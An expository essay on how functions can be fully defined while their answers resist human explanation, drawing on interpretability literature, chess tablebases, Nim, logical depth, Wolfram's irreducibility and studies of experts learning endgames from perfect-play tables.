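# Exactly Defined Functions Whose Answers People Cannot Explain

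## What does it mean to define a function, and what would explain one of its answers?

In mathematics, a function assigns to each member of one set, the domain, exactly one member of another, the codomain. The members of the domain are the function's inputs, and the members assigned to them are its answers. The assignment does not need to follow a formula or a pattern, or to have a reason behind it. Defining a particular function means settling its answer for each input, and a person can do that completely without being able to explain why a given answer is what it is.

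A chess program shows the gap between defining a function and explaining its answers. In *Human Window on the World* (1985), the computer scientist Donald Michie describes a program for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Thompson had no complete set of rules for that ending, so he had the machine work backwards through all four million positions and load the resulting moves into a table. The table gives the move to make in every position, but not why that move is right.

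People use the word "explanation" for several different things, and whether that player lacks an explanation depends on which one is meant. A much smaller function helps to distinguish them.

### Three ways to fix the majority of three bits

A bit is a 0 or a 1. The majority function takes three bits and returns the value that most of them have. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs, and each could receive either answer, so majority is one of 2⁸ = 256 different functions from three bits to one.

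One way to single it out is a lookup table, a complete list of the inputs, each with its answer:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Another definition is a procedure: add the three bits, and answer 1 if the sum is at least 2, otherwise 0. One can also state a condition that the answer must meet, such as being the bit that equals at least two of the three inputs. This condition doesn't say how to find that bit, and one must still prove that exactly one bit meets it for every input. Three bits have only two possible values, so some value must occur at least twice, and two different values cannot both occur twice among three bits. For other functions, a condition may determine answers that nobody has a practical way to find. Procedures and conditions both define a function by rule, because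 each fixes every answer without listing any.

The table, the procedure and the condition all define the same function, because a function is just its pairs of inputs and answers. They differ in how much longer they get as the number of input bits grows. For the majority of 101 bits, the procedure hardly changes (add the bits and check whether the sum is at least 51), while the table would need 2¹⁰¹ columns, about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Majority is unusual, because most functions have no description much shorter than their table. There are 2ᵐ possible tables with m one-bit answers, but fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹⁰ strings of bits are more than ten bits shorter than such a table. Each string can describe at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description that short.

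### Four requests behind "explain it"

Suppose a machine receives 110 and returns 1, and someone asks for an explanation. They may want the function's definition, which the table or the counting procedure gives. They may want to know why this answer holds. The first two bits are both 1, and two 1s are enough whatever the third bit is. They may want the steps of the computation. A machine that adds the bits would add 1 and 1 to get 2, add 0 to get 2 again, and return 1 because 2 reaches the threshold. Or they may want a description of the machine itself, such as a circuit with an AND gate for each pair of inputs and an OR gate that combines the results.

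A response to one of these requests may not answer the others. The table defines the function completely but doesn't explain why the entry for 110 is 1. The reason is that two 1s are enough for a majority, but this holds for every machine that computes majority, so it doesn't show what this machine did. A trace of the machine's steps can also leave out the reason. A machine that stores the table reads 110 as the binary number 6, goes to cell 6 and copies out the 1 stored there. That trace is complete, yet a person could follow every step without noticing that the 1s outnumber the 0s.

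Describing the system differs most from the other kinds of explanation when the system is wrong. If the AND gate for the first two bits breaks and always gives 0, the circuit returns 0 for 110. A description of the broken wiring fully explains that output, but there is no reason why the majority of 110 is 0, because the majority is 1.

The same split appears in a learned system, a program (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Someone can inspect such a model to find out how asthma lowers the score. Why those patients fared better is a separate question, and the reason is presumably that they received more aggressive treatment.

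### Tests for an explanation

Lipton complains that much of the literature on explaining models avoids the question of what makes an explanation correct, and sometimes just asks people which one they prefer. A firmer standard is that an explanation should be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the function or system does. It is completely faithful if it agrees on every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a notion of this kind for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. For a function of three bits, we can count the inputs on which an explanation agrees. "Copy the first bit" agrees with majority on six of the eight inputs and fails on 011 and 100.

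A person must also be able to hold the explanation in mind. Lipton calls the strict version of this requirement simulatability, which means that someone can contemplate the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation needed for a prediction. He notes that this could refer to the size of the model or to the length of its computation, which don't always grow together. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, may have an enormous number of branches but need only a few questions for any single answer. A few lines of instructions, on the other hand, may run for longer than anyone could follow. What counts as a reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude.

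Someone who has an explanation should also be able to use it to answer new cases, or at least to say what would have changed the answer. A person who knows the counting procedure can see that in 110, flipping the third bit makes no difference, while flipping either of the others changes the answer to 0. The rule "copy the first bit" gives the right answer for six of the eight inputs, including 110, and correctly predicts what happens when the first bit of 110 is flipped. But it wrongly implies that the second bit doesn't matter, which shows that an account can be right about an answer and still be wrong about what the answer depends on.

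The test of use also rules out some perfectly faithful accounts. *An analogy for interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who memorises all the weights of the language model GPT-2, the numbers adjusted during training. The post does not count this as interpreting the model, and adds that a person can know a rule perfectly and still be surprised by an example of it.

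### Why simple models pass, and what happens as they grow

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) considers only understanding what a trained model does across its inputs, not how it does it or how its predictions relate to the world. He takes from the philosophy of science the idea that people understand something to the extent that they can manipulate it, draw counterfactual inferences from it, or foresee its qualitative consequences without exact calculation. He asks why some models do well on all of these tests.

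His two main cases are linear models and small decision trees. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Here β is a constant. Because the inputs don't interact, raising X₁ by one unit always changes the output by w₁, whatever the other inputs are, and a person who knows how the function behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. With a tree, a person can't infer the answer in one region of the inputs from the answer in the next. People understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide up the inputs. The two families share almost no mathematical properties, and the only functions that belong to both are constant. Räz concludes that even this narrow kind of interpretability is not a single property. It generally falls as the number of inputs grows, the model gets bigger, the effect of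 a single input becomes less linear, and inputs interact in more complicated ways, with trade-offs among all four.

For three bits, majority fits both patterns. The sum of the bits is linear, although the cut-off at 2 introduces an interaction, since the third bit matters only when the first two differ. A decision tree with six end points can also compute it by checking the first two bits, answering at once if they agree, and otherwise returning the third. For 101 bits, the counting procedure is still easy to grasp, but any decision tree for the same function would need more than 10²⁹ end points. Räz stresses that people grasp a function through the form in which it is written.

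When no form is both short and exact, doing better on one test means doing worse on another. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe this conflict in distillation, a technique for replacing a neural network with a decision tree. One generates inputs, records the network's output for each, and trains a tree on the pairs. The tree can match the network as closely as one likes, but for useful networks a close match tends to be very large. Limiting the tree's depth makes it easier to understand but less accurate, and raising its accuracy again removes whatever understanding the approximation had brought.

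Another option is to explain only what the model does near a single input. Image classifiers often come with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Such an explanation can be small and fairly accurate near that input, but it may not apply to new cases. Lipton warns that moving one pixel can produce a very different map. He worries more about explanations in plain language, which may be plausible without being faithful to the model. One research group, for example, trained a second model to put a game-playing program's strategy into words by imitating explanations from human players, so the training rewarded explanations for resembling what people say.

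### Does an explanation need someone who understands it?

Erasmus and colleagues would object to how the word "explanation" has been used so far. They think neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are, and that the difficulty is in understanding the explanations. They start from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. In the oldest, one explains an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law.

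Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. An explanation of why it put an image in a certain class consists of the weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the principle that the output goes to the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises. If a law among the premises were replaced with a hundred laws that together entail it, the premises would be much harder to survey, but the classification would still follow from them, so by this standard they would still explain it. Erasmus and colleagues make parallel arguments for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanation, and conclude that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. It does make an explanation harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person. They use "interpretation"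 to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

The opposing view makes the audience part of the definition of an explanation. As Erasmus and colleagues report it, van Fraassen and Achinstein find the traditional accounts incomplete without such pragmatic elements, and Potochnik asks for a proper relationship between an explanation and those who receive it. Taken to its limit, this view implies that a list of weights nobody can understand is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that most theories of understanding require a person to have an explanation first, and that it does not follow that there is no explanation without understanding. Their logic is correct, but someone who makes understanding part of the definition never relied on that inference, so the reply does little to settle the disagreement, which remains a choice about how to use the word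 "explanation".

Broniatowski (2021) offers another usage in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. The report uses "explanation" only for a description of the mechanism behind an output, and "interpretation" only for what the output means to someone with a decision to make. If a program turns down an application to rent a flat, the explanation gives the coefficients of the program's equation and shows that the applicant's score fell below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should establish one.

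From here on, an explanation is an account of why an answer holds that a person can follow and use on new cases. This follows the pragmatic view of the word, for a practical reason. If deduction from a complete description were enough, every output of every working program would have an explanation, and the word would no longer distinguish the counting rule for majority from Thompson's four million stored moves. A bare list of moves may not amount to a law, but the moves could also be deduced from the program that generated them. Very little is lost by using the word this way, because what Erasmus and colleagues would call an explanation that nobody understands can still be called a definition, a trace of the computation or a description of the system.

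A drawback of this usage is that explanations become relative to what people already know. Broniatowski advises designers to ask for whom a system should be explainable. In one of his examples, four programs sort online behaviour into malicious and harmless, and the least accurate is right 26.7% of the time. A novice would discard it, but a computer scientist would see that, with only two classes, swapping the labels gives 73.3% accuracy. Similarly, the claim that nobody can explain an answer is about people with certain concepts and a certain amount of time, and a new concept may make it false. An explanation's faithfulness, however, does not depend on the reader. For example, the rule "copy the first bit" gives the wrong answer for 011 regardless of what the reader knows.

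## How can a short definition produce answers that nobody can explain?

Most functions have no description much shorter than a full table of their inputs and outputs, but perfect play in chess does. The rules and a four-step procedure determine the correct result of every position, yet strong players can't explain why some of those results hold. In such cases, the difficulty lies in getting from the short description to an answer.

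### Four steps that settle chess

Backward induction means working out a game from its end towards its beginning. In chess, take a position to include whose turn it is and anything else that affects the legal moves. The procedure marks positions as won or lost for the player whose turn it is:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move from it leads to a position marked lost.
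3. Mark a position as lost if it has legal moves and all of them lead to positions marked won.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither of them marks anything new. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

There are finitely many positions, so the marking must stop. Suppose a player then faces an unmarked position that isn't a stalemate. No move from it leads to a position marked lost, or step 2 would have marked it. At least one move leads to another unmarked position, or step 3 would have marked it. Each player can keep choosing unmarked positions, so neither can force a win.

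It follows that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Writers usually call this Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper and found that most modern accounts of it are partly wrong. Zermelo did not use backward induction, which seems to have first appeared in a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He mainly wanted to know how long a forced win could take, and claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. Dénes König found a gap in his argument, and László Kalmár closed it in a paper that also stated the three-way result clearly. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extended that result to every two-player game with complete information, alternating moves and a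 finite number of stages.

The theorem doesn't establish which of the three results holds for chess, and nobody can run the procedure on the full game to find out. The number of possible move sequences grows quickly, from 20 after one move to 400 after two and 8,902 after three. People have run the procedure on endings with only a few pieces and stored the results in tables called tablebases. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) reports that even for a single ending, no known method takes much less work than going backwards through all its positions.

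Chess on large boards provably has no quick method of solution. Regan notes that chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of a game, is complete for the class EXP, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some problems in that class provably have no method whose running time grows only as a power of n, so n × n chess has none either. If a rule limits the length of games, the problem becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows whether all of those have quick methods. Neither result rules out a shortcut on the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

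The LessWrong post *An analogy for interpretability* imagines a computer large enough to run backward induction on all of chess. Almost anyone could understand the program. It would never lose a game it could have drawn or won, but its particular wins would still be surprising. The post attributes these wins to the giant game tree and suggests that interpreting the program would mean fitting the whole tree into one's head. In the comments, a reader proposes that interpretability is related to low Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The reply is that the chess table has low Kolmogorov complexity and is still not interpretable.

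The same reader points out that the table's complexity depends on the method used to choose between equally good moves. If the method always takes the first in alphabetical order, a short program can generate the table. If it chooses at random, the table contains a record of those random choices, and no short program can reproduce them.

A short program can still produce answers that are hard to explain. The size of the game tree can't be the only reason, because some games have enormous trees and answers that anyone can work out.

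### Nim, a large game with a simple rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Backward induction works here too, and Heller (2026), in *Zermelo's Theorem*, programs it in a tutorial. But with ten heaps of 1,000 objects each, backward induction would have to mark 1,001¹⁰ positions, or about 10³⁰.

A player can skip the marking by writing each heap's size in binary and adding the numbers without carrying. Each column adds to 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and to 1 if it contains an odd number. If the sum is 0, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise, that player can win. For ten heaps of 1,000, this means adding ten 10-digit binary numbers.

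| Heap | Binary | Heap | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 3 | 011 |
| 5 | 101 | 5 | 101 |
| 6 | 110 | 7 | 111 |
| Sum | 000 | Sum | 001 |

With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the sum is 0 and the player to move loses. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the sum is 1, so the player to move can win by bringing it back to 0. This requires changing only the last binary digit of one heap's size. All three sizes end in 1 in binary, so taking one object from any heap wins. For example, taking it from the heap of 7 leaves the opponent with 3, 5 and 6.

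The proof is short. When all the heaps are empty, the sum is 0 and the player to move has lost. From a sum of 0, any move changes at least one binary digit of exactly one heap, so the sum can't stay at 0. From any other sum, the player can reach 0 by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column that adds up to 1, then flipping that heap's digit in every column that adds up to 1. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. A player who does this once can do it every turn until the objects run out and the opponent loses.

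This also explains why one move wins and another loses. Suppose a player facing heaps of 3, 5 and 7 takes two objects from the heap of 7, leaving 3, 5 and 5. The opponent can remove the heap of 3, which leaves two equal heaps, and then answer each move by taking the same number from the other heap. The opponent therefore takes the last object.

The size of a computation doesn't determine whether its result has an explanation. Backward induction is a short procedure for solving both chess and Nim, but it takes far too long to run. Nim also has a short procedure that runs quickly. Nobody has found one for chess or proved that none exists.

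### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring how much computation it takes to turn a short description into the object it describes. This measure, called logical depth, is roughly the time a standard computer needs to produce the object from its shortest program. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reprints his example of an ephemeris, a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from having to calculate the later positions.

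Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that random strings and very regular strings are both shallow. The shortest program for a long series of coin tosses contains the series and prints it, and a small loop can quickly print a million zeros. A short program can also print a deep string, but only slowly. Bennett suggests the second million digits of pi as a possible example, since the obvious short program has to compute the first million as well. He adds that nobody has proved those digits deep.

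The running time of the shortest program is a fragile measure, because a program only a few bits longer might run much faster. Bennett's full definition, in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), therefore covers all the programs that produce an object. The object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in under d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. This means that any faster program contains at least s bits of unnecessary detail.

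Bennett proved that deep strings exist. For a large number N, a short program can simulate all computations for up to 2ᴺ steps, then print the first N-bit string that a randomly typed program would have less than a 2⁻ᴺᐟ² chance of producing in that time. Such a string must exist because there are 2ᴺ strings of that length, and at most 2ᴺᐟ² of them can reach that threshold, since the chances add up to at most 1. This description defines the string completely, but every program that prints it in fewer than 2ᴺ steps is much longer than the shortest program that prints it. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) shows that the running time of shortest programs can rise faster than any computable function.

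Bennett's abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), also summarises a proven "slow growth" law, under which no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones. This limits how people can explain a deep list of answers. No short rule can quickly give every answer on the list, because a list with such a rule would be shallow.

Regan applies the idea to chess. The rules fit on half a page, and one more line can specify the part of the table needed to play on from a given position. That part is deep if nobody can produce it without building nearly the whole table, but it is not known whether this is the case. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) measures a string's depth relative to its length. By that standard the complete table is not very deep, because backward induction needs only a modest amount of computation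 for each position. A small extract from the table could be much deeper for its length.

Depth is of little use for judging a single answer such as "Won", because a short, fast program can print it. According to Bennett, depth typically becomes reasonably stable only for strings longer than a few thousand bits. There is also no general method for calculating depth, because a string that looks random may be the output of a short program that runs for an extremely long time.

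### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram looks at the steps of a process instead of the length of its description. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can reach its outcome with much less work than carrying out the steps. Two simple systems he studies, rule 30 and rule 90, illustrate the difference between irreducible and reducible processes. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

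Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Two steps of this rule have the same effect as a single step in which each cell looks two places to either side, because the cell's own colour enters twice and cancels out. Four steps are equivalent to looking four places away, and the same holds for every power of 2. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2:

524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64 = 1,000,000

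Seven jumps can therefore replace a million steps. If the row starts with one black cell, the black cells after a million steps are exactly those you can reach from it by moving left or right by each of those seven numbers in turn. There are 2⁷ = 128 such cells, and anyone can check whether a given cell is one of them.

Rule 30 looks almost as simple as rule 90. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell, the centre cell is black, black, white, black and black over the first five rows. Nobody knows a way to jump ahead as one can with rule 90. One can always write a rule that performs several steps at once, but *Wolfram Science*, the online edition of Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*,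 notes that such a rule is itself more complicated. For rule 30, a cell's colour after ten steps depends on 21 starting cells, so a table for doing ten steps at once would need 2²¹ entries, or about two million.

Computing N rows of such a pattern step by step takes about N² operations. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) describes the central column of a cellular automaton, a system of this kind, as a presumably deep sequence. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth cell of rule 30's centre column always takes at least about n steps of work, so irreducibility was then a conjecture even for this example.

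Wolfram's general claim that irreducibility is common rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other system can. The principle is a hypothesis. Computer scientists have proved that some problems, such as n × n chess, can't be solved much faster than a given time limit, but these proofs don't show that the same is true of rule 30 or most natural processes.

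In August 2024, Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* extended the argument to trained systems. He built grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, changed the rule of one cell at a time at random, and kept every change that didn't make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The search succeeded, but most of its solutions had no visible plan. Wolfram could build an easily understood solution by hand by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but the search normally missed it. A grid he built from the formula for rule 30's update function was easy to follow but considerably larger than the ones the search found.

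Wolfram concludes that people can trace every step of a trained system but can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it does. He allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of reducibility, where part of the computation has a shortcut.

Wolfram's experiments make this plausible but don't prove it. The grids are small, he judges largely from pictures whether they can be understood, and he expects but doesn't show that the processes inside them are irreducible. The search misses a simple solution to the 50-step task, so a trained system can be hard to understand even when its task isn't. Bernstein (2026), in a short, admiring notice of the essay, thinks learning may work this way "in this case at least and perhaps in all cases". One reader told Wolfram that the argument should be linked to Bayesian inference, which the reader described as provably the best form of statistical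 inference under broad conditions.

### Functions designed to have no usable pattern

Cryptographers look for functions with short definitions and answers that seem to follow no pattern. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, since nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key to produce answers that no efficient test can distinguish from answers chosen at random. A 128-bit key and a few pages of instructions can define more answers than anyone could list.

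Even someone with the key has little more than a way to compute the answers. Designers usually want changing one input bit to flip about half the output bits, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next.

Unlike chess, these functions take a computer only a tiny fraction of a second per answer. A long list of their answers is shallow in Bennett's sense, because a short program can print it quickly. So a function can lack an explanation even when its computation is short. People know of no relation between input and answer that is simpler than the steps themselves. Someone without the key must also find the short program. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is hard to work out a near-shortest program from the object itself.

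*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) cites another of his examples, the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. That phrase defines the number exactly, but finding it requires factoring a 41-digit number. Computers can now do this in seconds, so the difficulty of such an example depends partly on the methods people have discovered.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle a famous open question by showing that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Researchers have proved that if one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom functions. Bennett adds that if strong pseudorandom generators exist, computers with limited memory can produce exponentially deep outputs. People trust a particular cipher mostly because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it.

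### Is the procedure itself the explanation?

One could object that a person who understands the procedure in these cases already has the explanation, since backward induction determines the value of every chess position and a cipher's instructions determine every output. Bennett's theory of depth starts from a similar idea. He compares the programs that produce an output to rival explanations of a phenomenon, and treats the shortest as the most plausible. In *An analogy for interpretability*, an imaginary researcher makes a cruder version of the argument, claiming to have solved interpretability because a neural network only multiplies matrices.

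The objection is right for small cases. If White can force checkmate in two moves, a player can check every reply by Black and see that none of them helps. This check is backward induction on a small tree, and it fully explains why the first move wins.

In longer cases, the procedure shows what fixes the result but doesn't explain why one move works and another doesn't. Regan, an international master, describes an ending in which White can force mate in 99 moves. The only winning first move is a quiet step aside by the king, which he admits he doesn't understand. Backward induction does give a reason, which is that the king move leads to a position marked lost for Black and the other moves don't. But the same reason, with the names changed, applies to any position in any game that has only one winning move. It doesn't show which features of this position matter, or whether the king move would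 still win if a pawn stood one square further forward. In Nim, a player can answer such questions at once from the binary sum.

Judged by the tests for an explanation, the procedure is completely faithful and easy to remember, but nobody can use it on new cases because nobody can carry it out. Human limits count here because an explanation is taken to be something a person can follow and use, even though a defender could say that the limitation is in people and not in the procedure, much as Erasmus and colleagues say of neural networks.

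The defender has a better reply for positions where there may be no reason shorter than the tree of moves. The procedure would then be all that anyone could offer in answer to "why this move?", but it would only define the answer, which would have no explanation. It is hard to tell which chess positions, if any, are like this. A player who had a complete list of won and lost Nim positions but didn't know the binary rule would also have no reason to give for most of them. There is no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth, so a long, unsuccessful search for a rule doesn't show that none exists.

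## What happened when chess experts studied tables of perfect play?

Failing to find a rule is stronger evidence that the answers are hard to explain when the person searching already has every answer. Tables of perfect play give chess players every answer for endings with only a few pieces. A player can look up the result of any of these positions, propose a reason for it, and test that reason on other positions. Players can also play against the table, which makes it possible to measure how much of an ending they have learned.

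### Counting back from checkmate

A tablebase program applies the marking procedure to chess by taking moves back, and it records how far each position is from the win. Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a8, and Black has only a king, on g8. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) Black is checkmated, so the program marks the position 0. Before its last move, the rook stood on one of the squares from a1 to a7. The program marks each of those positions 1, with White to move.

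If Black's king is on h8 and the rook is on a1, with Black to move, the king can only go to g8. That leads to a position marked 1, so this position gets a 2. If White's king is on f6 instead of g6 and it is White's turn, White cannot mate immediately but can reach the position marked 2 by moving the king to g6, so this position gets a 3. The numbers count half-moves, one for each player's turn, so a 3 means mate on White's second move.

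In *How God plays chess*, published by the software company ChessBase, co-founder Frederic Friedel recalls how Thompson explained the method to him. For queen against rook, the program went through about 1.9 million positions in half a day on a mainframe. It gave over 1.7 million of them a number between 0 and 61, so the longest win takes 31 moves.

A capture turns one ending into another with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. It saves a great deal of work by treating pawnless positions as the same if one is a rotation or reflection of the other. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, count the arrangements for queen against two bishops. Five pieces on 64 squares have more than a billion arrangements. Counting rotations and reflections as one leaves 462 placements of the two kings. Each bishop stays on the 32 squares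 of its own colour and the queen has 64 squares, which gives 462 × 32 × 32 × 64 = 30,277,632 arrangements. Michie and Hayes-Michie also set out to rebuild the table from scratch, because they knew of no other way to check the one Thompson had given them.

Complete tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions, according to a comment under *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the free chess site Lichess, and fill 18.4 terabytes, according to Silver (2022), *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*. By 2022, Marc Bourzutschky had also computed the eight-piece endings with no pawns or with a pair of pawns blocking each other. Only a capture can free a blocked pawn, and it leaves a seven-piece ending whose result is already known. These tables took up 70 terabytes, and Silver expected the full eight-piece set to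 need more than 700. Bourzutschky had paused the work by then. Lichess now offers the tables for opposing pawns, which are only part of the eight-piece set.

### Roycroft's two bishops

For more than a century, chess books treated two bishops against a knight as a draw in most positions. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive formation in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square with its king beside it. Thompson's 1983 table showed that the bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions, even against this formation. The longest win takes 66 moves.

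Thompson had computed the table at the suggestion of John Roycroft, the editor of *EG*, a quarterly magazine on chess endings. Roycroft then made himself the subject of an experiment. He describes it in his paper *Expert Against Oracle*, which Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint with their report. He had picked an ending that was too complex to master unaided, and he wanted to find out how well a specialist could learn it. The experiment would measure his play before and after he had free use of the table.

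Roycroft began studying in October 1984 with only a few sample lines from the table, and his record of the work grew to over 200 pages. In 1985 he played ten test games with the bishops against the table's perfect defence, winning eight and abandoning two. Perfect play would have needed 38% as many moves as he used. At that rate, the longest win would take about 174 moves.

In the second part of the experiment, Roycroft could look up any position and see all the best moves and the number of moves left to the win. Michie and Hayes-Michie write that he couldn't master the entire ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". Their summary has no score for this part to compare with the 38%, so we can't tell from it how much the table helped him. Roycroft wrote to other analysts that *EG* was publishing detailed descriptions of how to win the ending, which he had learned through long work with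 the table. We can't tell from his own judgement of the descriptions how well he or his readers could play from them.

He had already divided a 66-move win into five phases in *EG* in November 1983, before he began his study:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Black's pieces slowly give way in the centre and retreat into the Kling and Horwitz formation, in about 14 moves.
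3. White spends about eight moves reaching one of only four known positions that force Black's king out of the formation and prevent Black from setting it up again in any corner.
4. Black fights for freedom and often seems close to getting it. After more than 20 moves, the king ends up on the edge near a corner with the knight beside it.
5. Black loses the knight in the last 12 moves or so, whether it stays near the king or runs away.

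In each of the first three phases, White has something to aim for. In the third, for example, a player can memorise the four positions and try to reach one of them. Roycroft could say how the fourth phase ends, but he found no account of it in any textbook and described it as marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". His description is accurate about the outcome, but it would not help a player partway through those 20 moves to choose the next one.

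### Rook against knight and queen against rook

Roycroft had done much better with rook against knight. He claimed to have mastered the positions that the rook can win, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against a table in 1980, he made no mistakes. Nobody fully knew that ending before the table existed either, so the lack of an established theory doesn't explain why he failed to master the two bishops.

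The best measurements of human play come from queen against rook. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, reconstructs two games that the American grandmaster Walter Browne played with the queen against Thompson's table in 1977. Browne started 31 moves from the win and had 50 moves and two hours to finish. In the first game he stopped after 45 moves, still nine moves from winning. He had made 12 inaccurate moves, which added 23 moves to the win. After a week of preparation, he won in exactly 50 moves, again with 12 inaccuracies, which added 19 moves. Jansen doubts that Browne had learned much, because the two games followed a similar course for 30 moves, and he thinks Browne was slightly lucky to find a repeating pattern that led straight to the win.

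Jansen also checked 24 games between masters that reached this ending. None of the players with the queen made a move that gave up the win, but each of their moves lost an average of 0.72 of a move compared with perfect play. Against a perfect defender, they would have taken about four times as long as necessary, and could expect to win within 50 moves only from positions at most 14 moves from the end. The players with the rook lost more, an average of 0.83 of a move, so the errors roughly cancelled out and the queen won slightly faster than it would have if both sides had played perfectly. Jansen thinks this is why players believed the ending was easy before they had the table.

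Roycroft's ratio and Jansen's error rates can both be expressed as the average progress towards the win per move, where perfect play scores 1.

| Ending | Player | Progress per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rook against knight | Roycroft, after study | 1 |
| Queen against rook | Browne, first game | 0.49 |
| Queen against rook | Browne, a week later | 0.62 |
| Queen against rook | Masters in 24 games, corrected for the defenders' errors | 0.28 |
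| Queen against rook | Two masters without preparation | about −0.5 |
| Two bishops against knight | Roycroft, after study without the table | 0.38 |

The two unprepared masters started 12 moves from the win and on average got further from it. The scores are only roughly comparable because, as Jansen points out, they depend on the starting position and the length of the game. Still, Roycroft's 38% seems less of a failure given that the masters scored 28% in an ending that most of them would have called trivial.

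Several of Friedel's stories on ChessBase fit these measurements. Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, in a hurry in a Brussels press room, tried to win with the queen against a computer and couldn't. Grandmaster Artur Yusupov failed to do it in 50 moves. In 1983, Kasparov had needed only about ten moves to make a human defender, Viktor Korchnoi, resign. Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship, lost his winning chances against the table one evening when he was 14, thought about the ending in bed, and by Friedel's account played it flawlessly the next morning. Friedel doesn't give the moves, so "flawlessly" could mean that Leko played the best move every time or just that he won. If the story is right, failing on a first attempt is poor evidence that an ending is too hard for a person.

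### What makes an ending possible to master?

The longest win takes 27 moves in rook against knight, 31 in queen against rook and 66 in two bishops against knight, and the results suggest the same order of difficulty. However, the longest win may occur in only one or two positions, so Jansen prefers to measure difficulty by counting the positions in which a player would have to look more than five moves ahead to find the win. Queen against rook has about 1.18 million of these, roughly eight times as many as rook against knight.

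The regularity of the answers could matter too. In king and pawn against king, many of the wins have the same short explanation. A 1998 paper by Guy Haworth and M. Velliste, which accompanies Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, reports that in 75.7% of the won positions with Black to move, White only has to run the pawn up the board. Yet even in this ending, a player rated 2342, which is master strength, missed a win.

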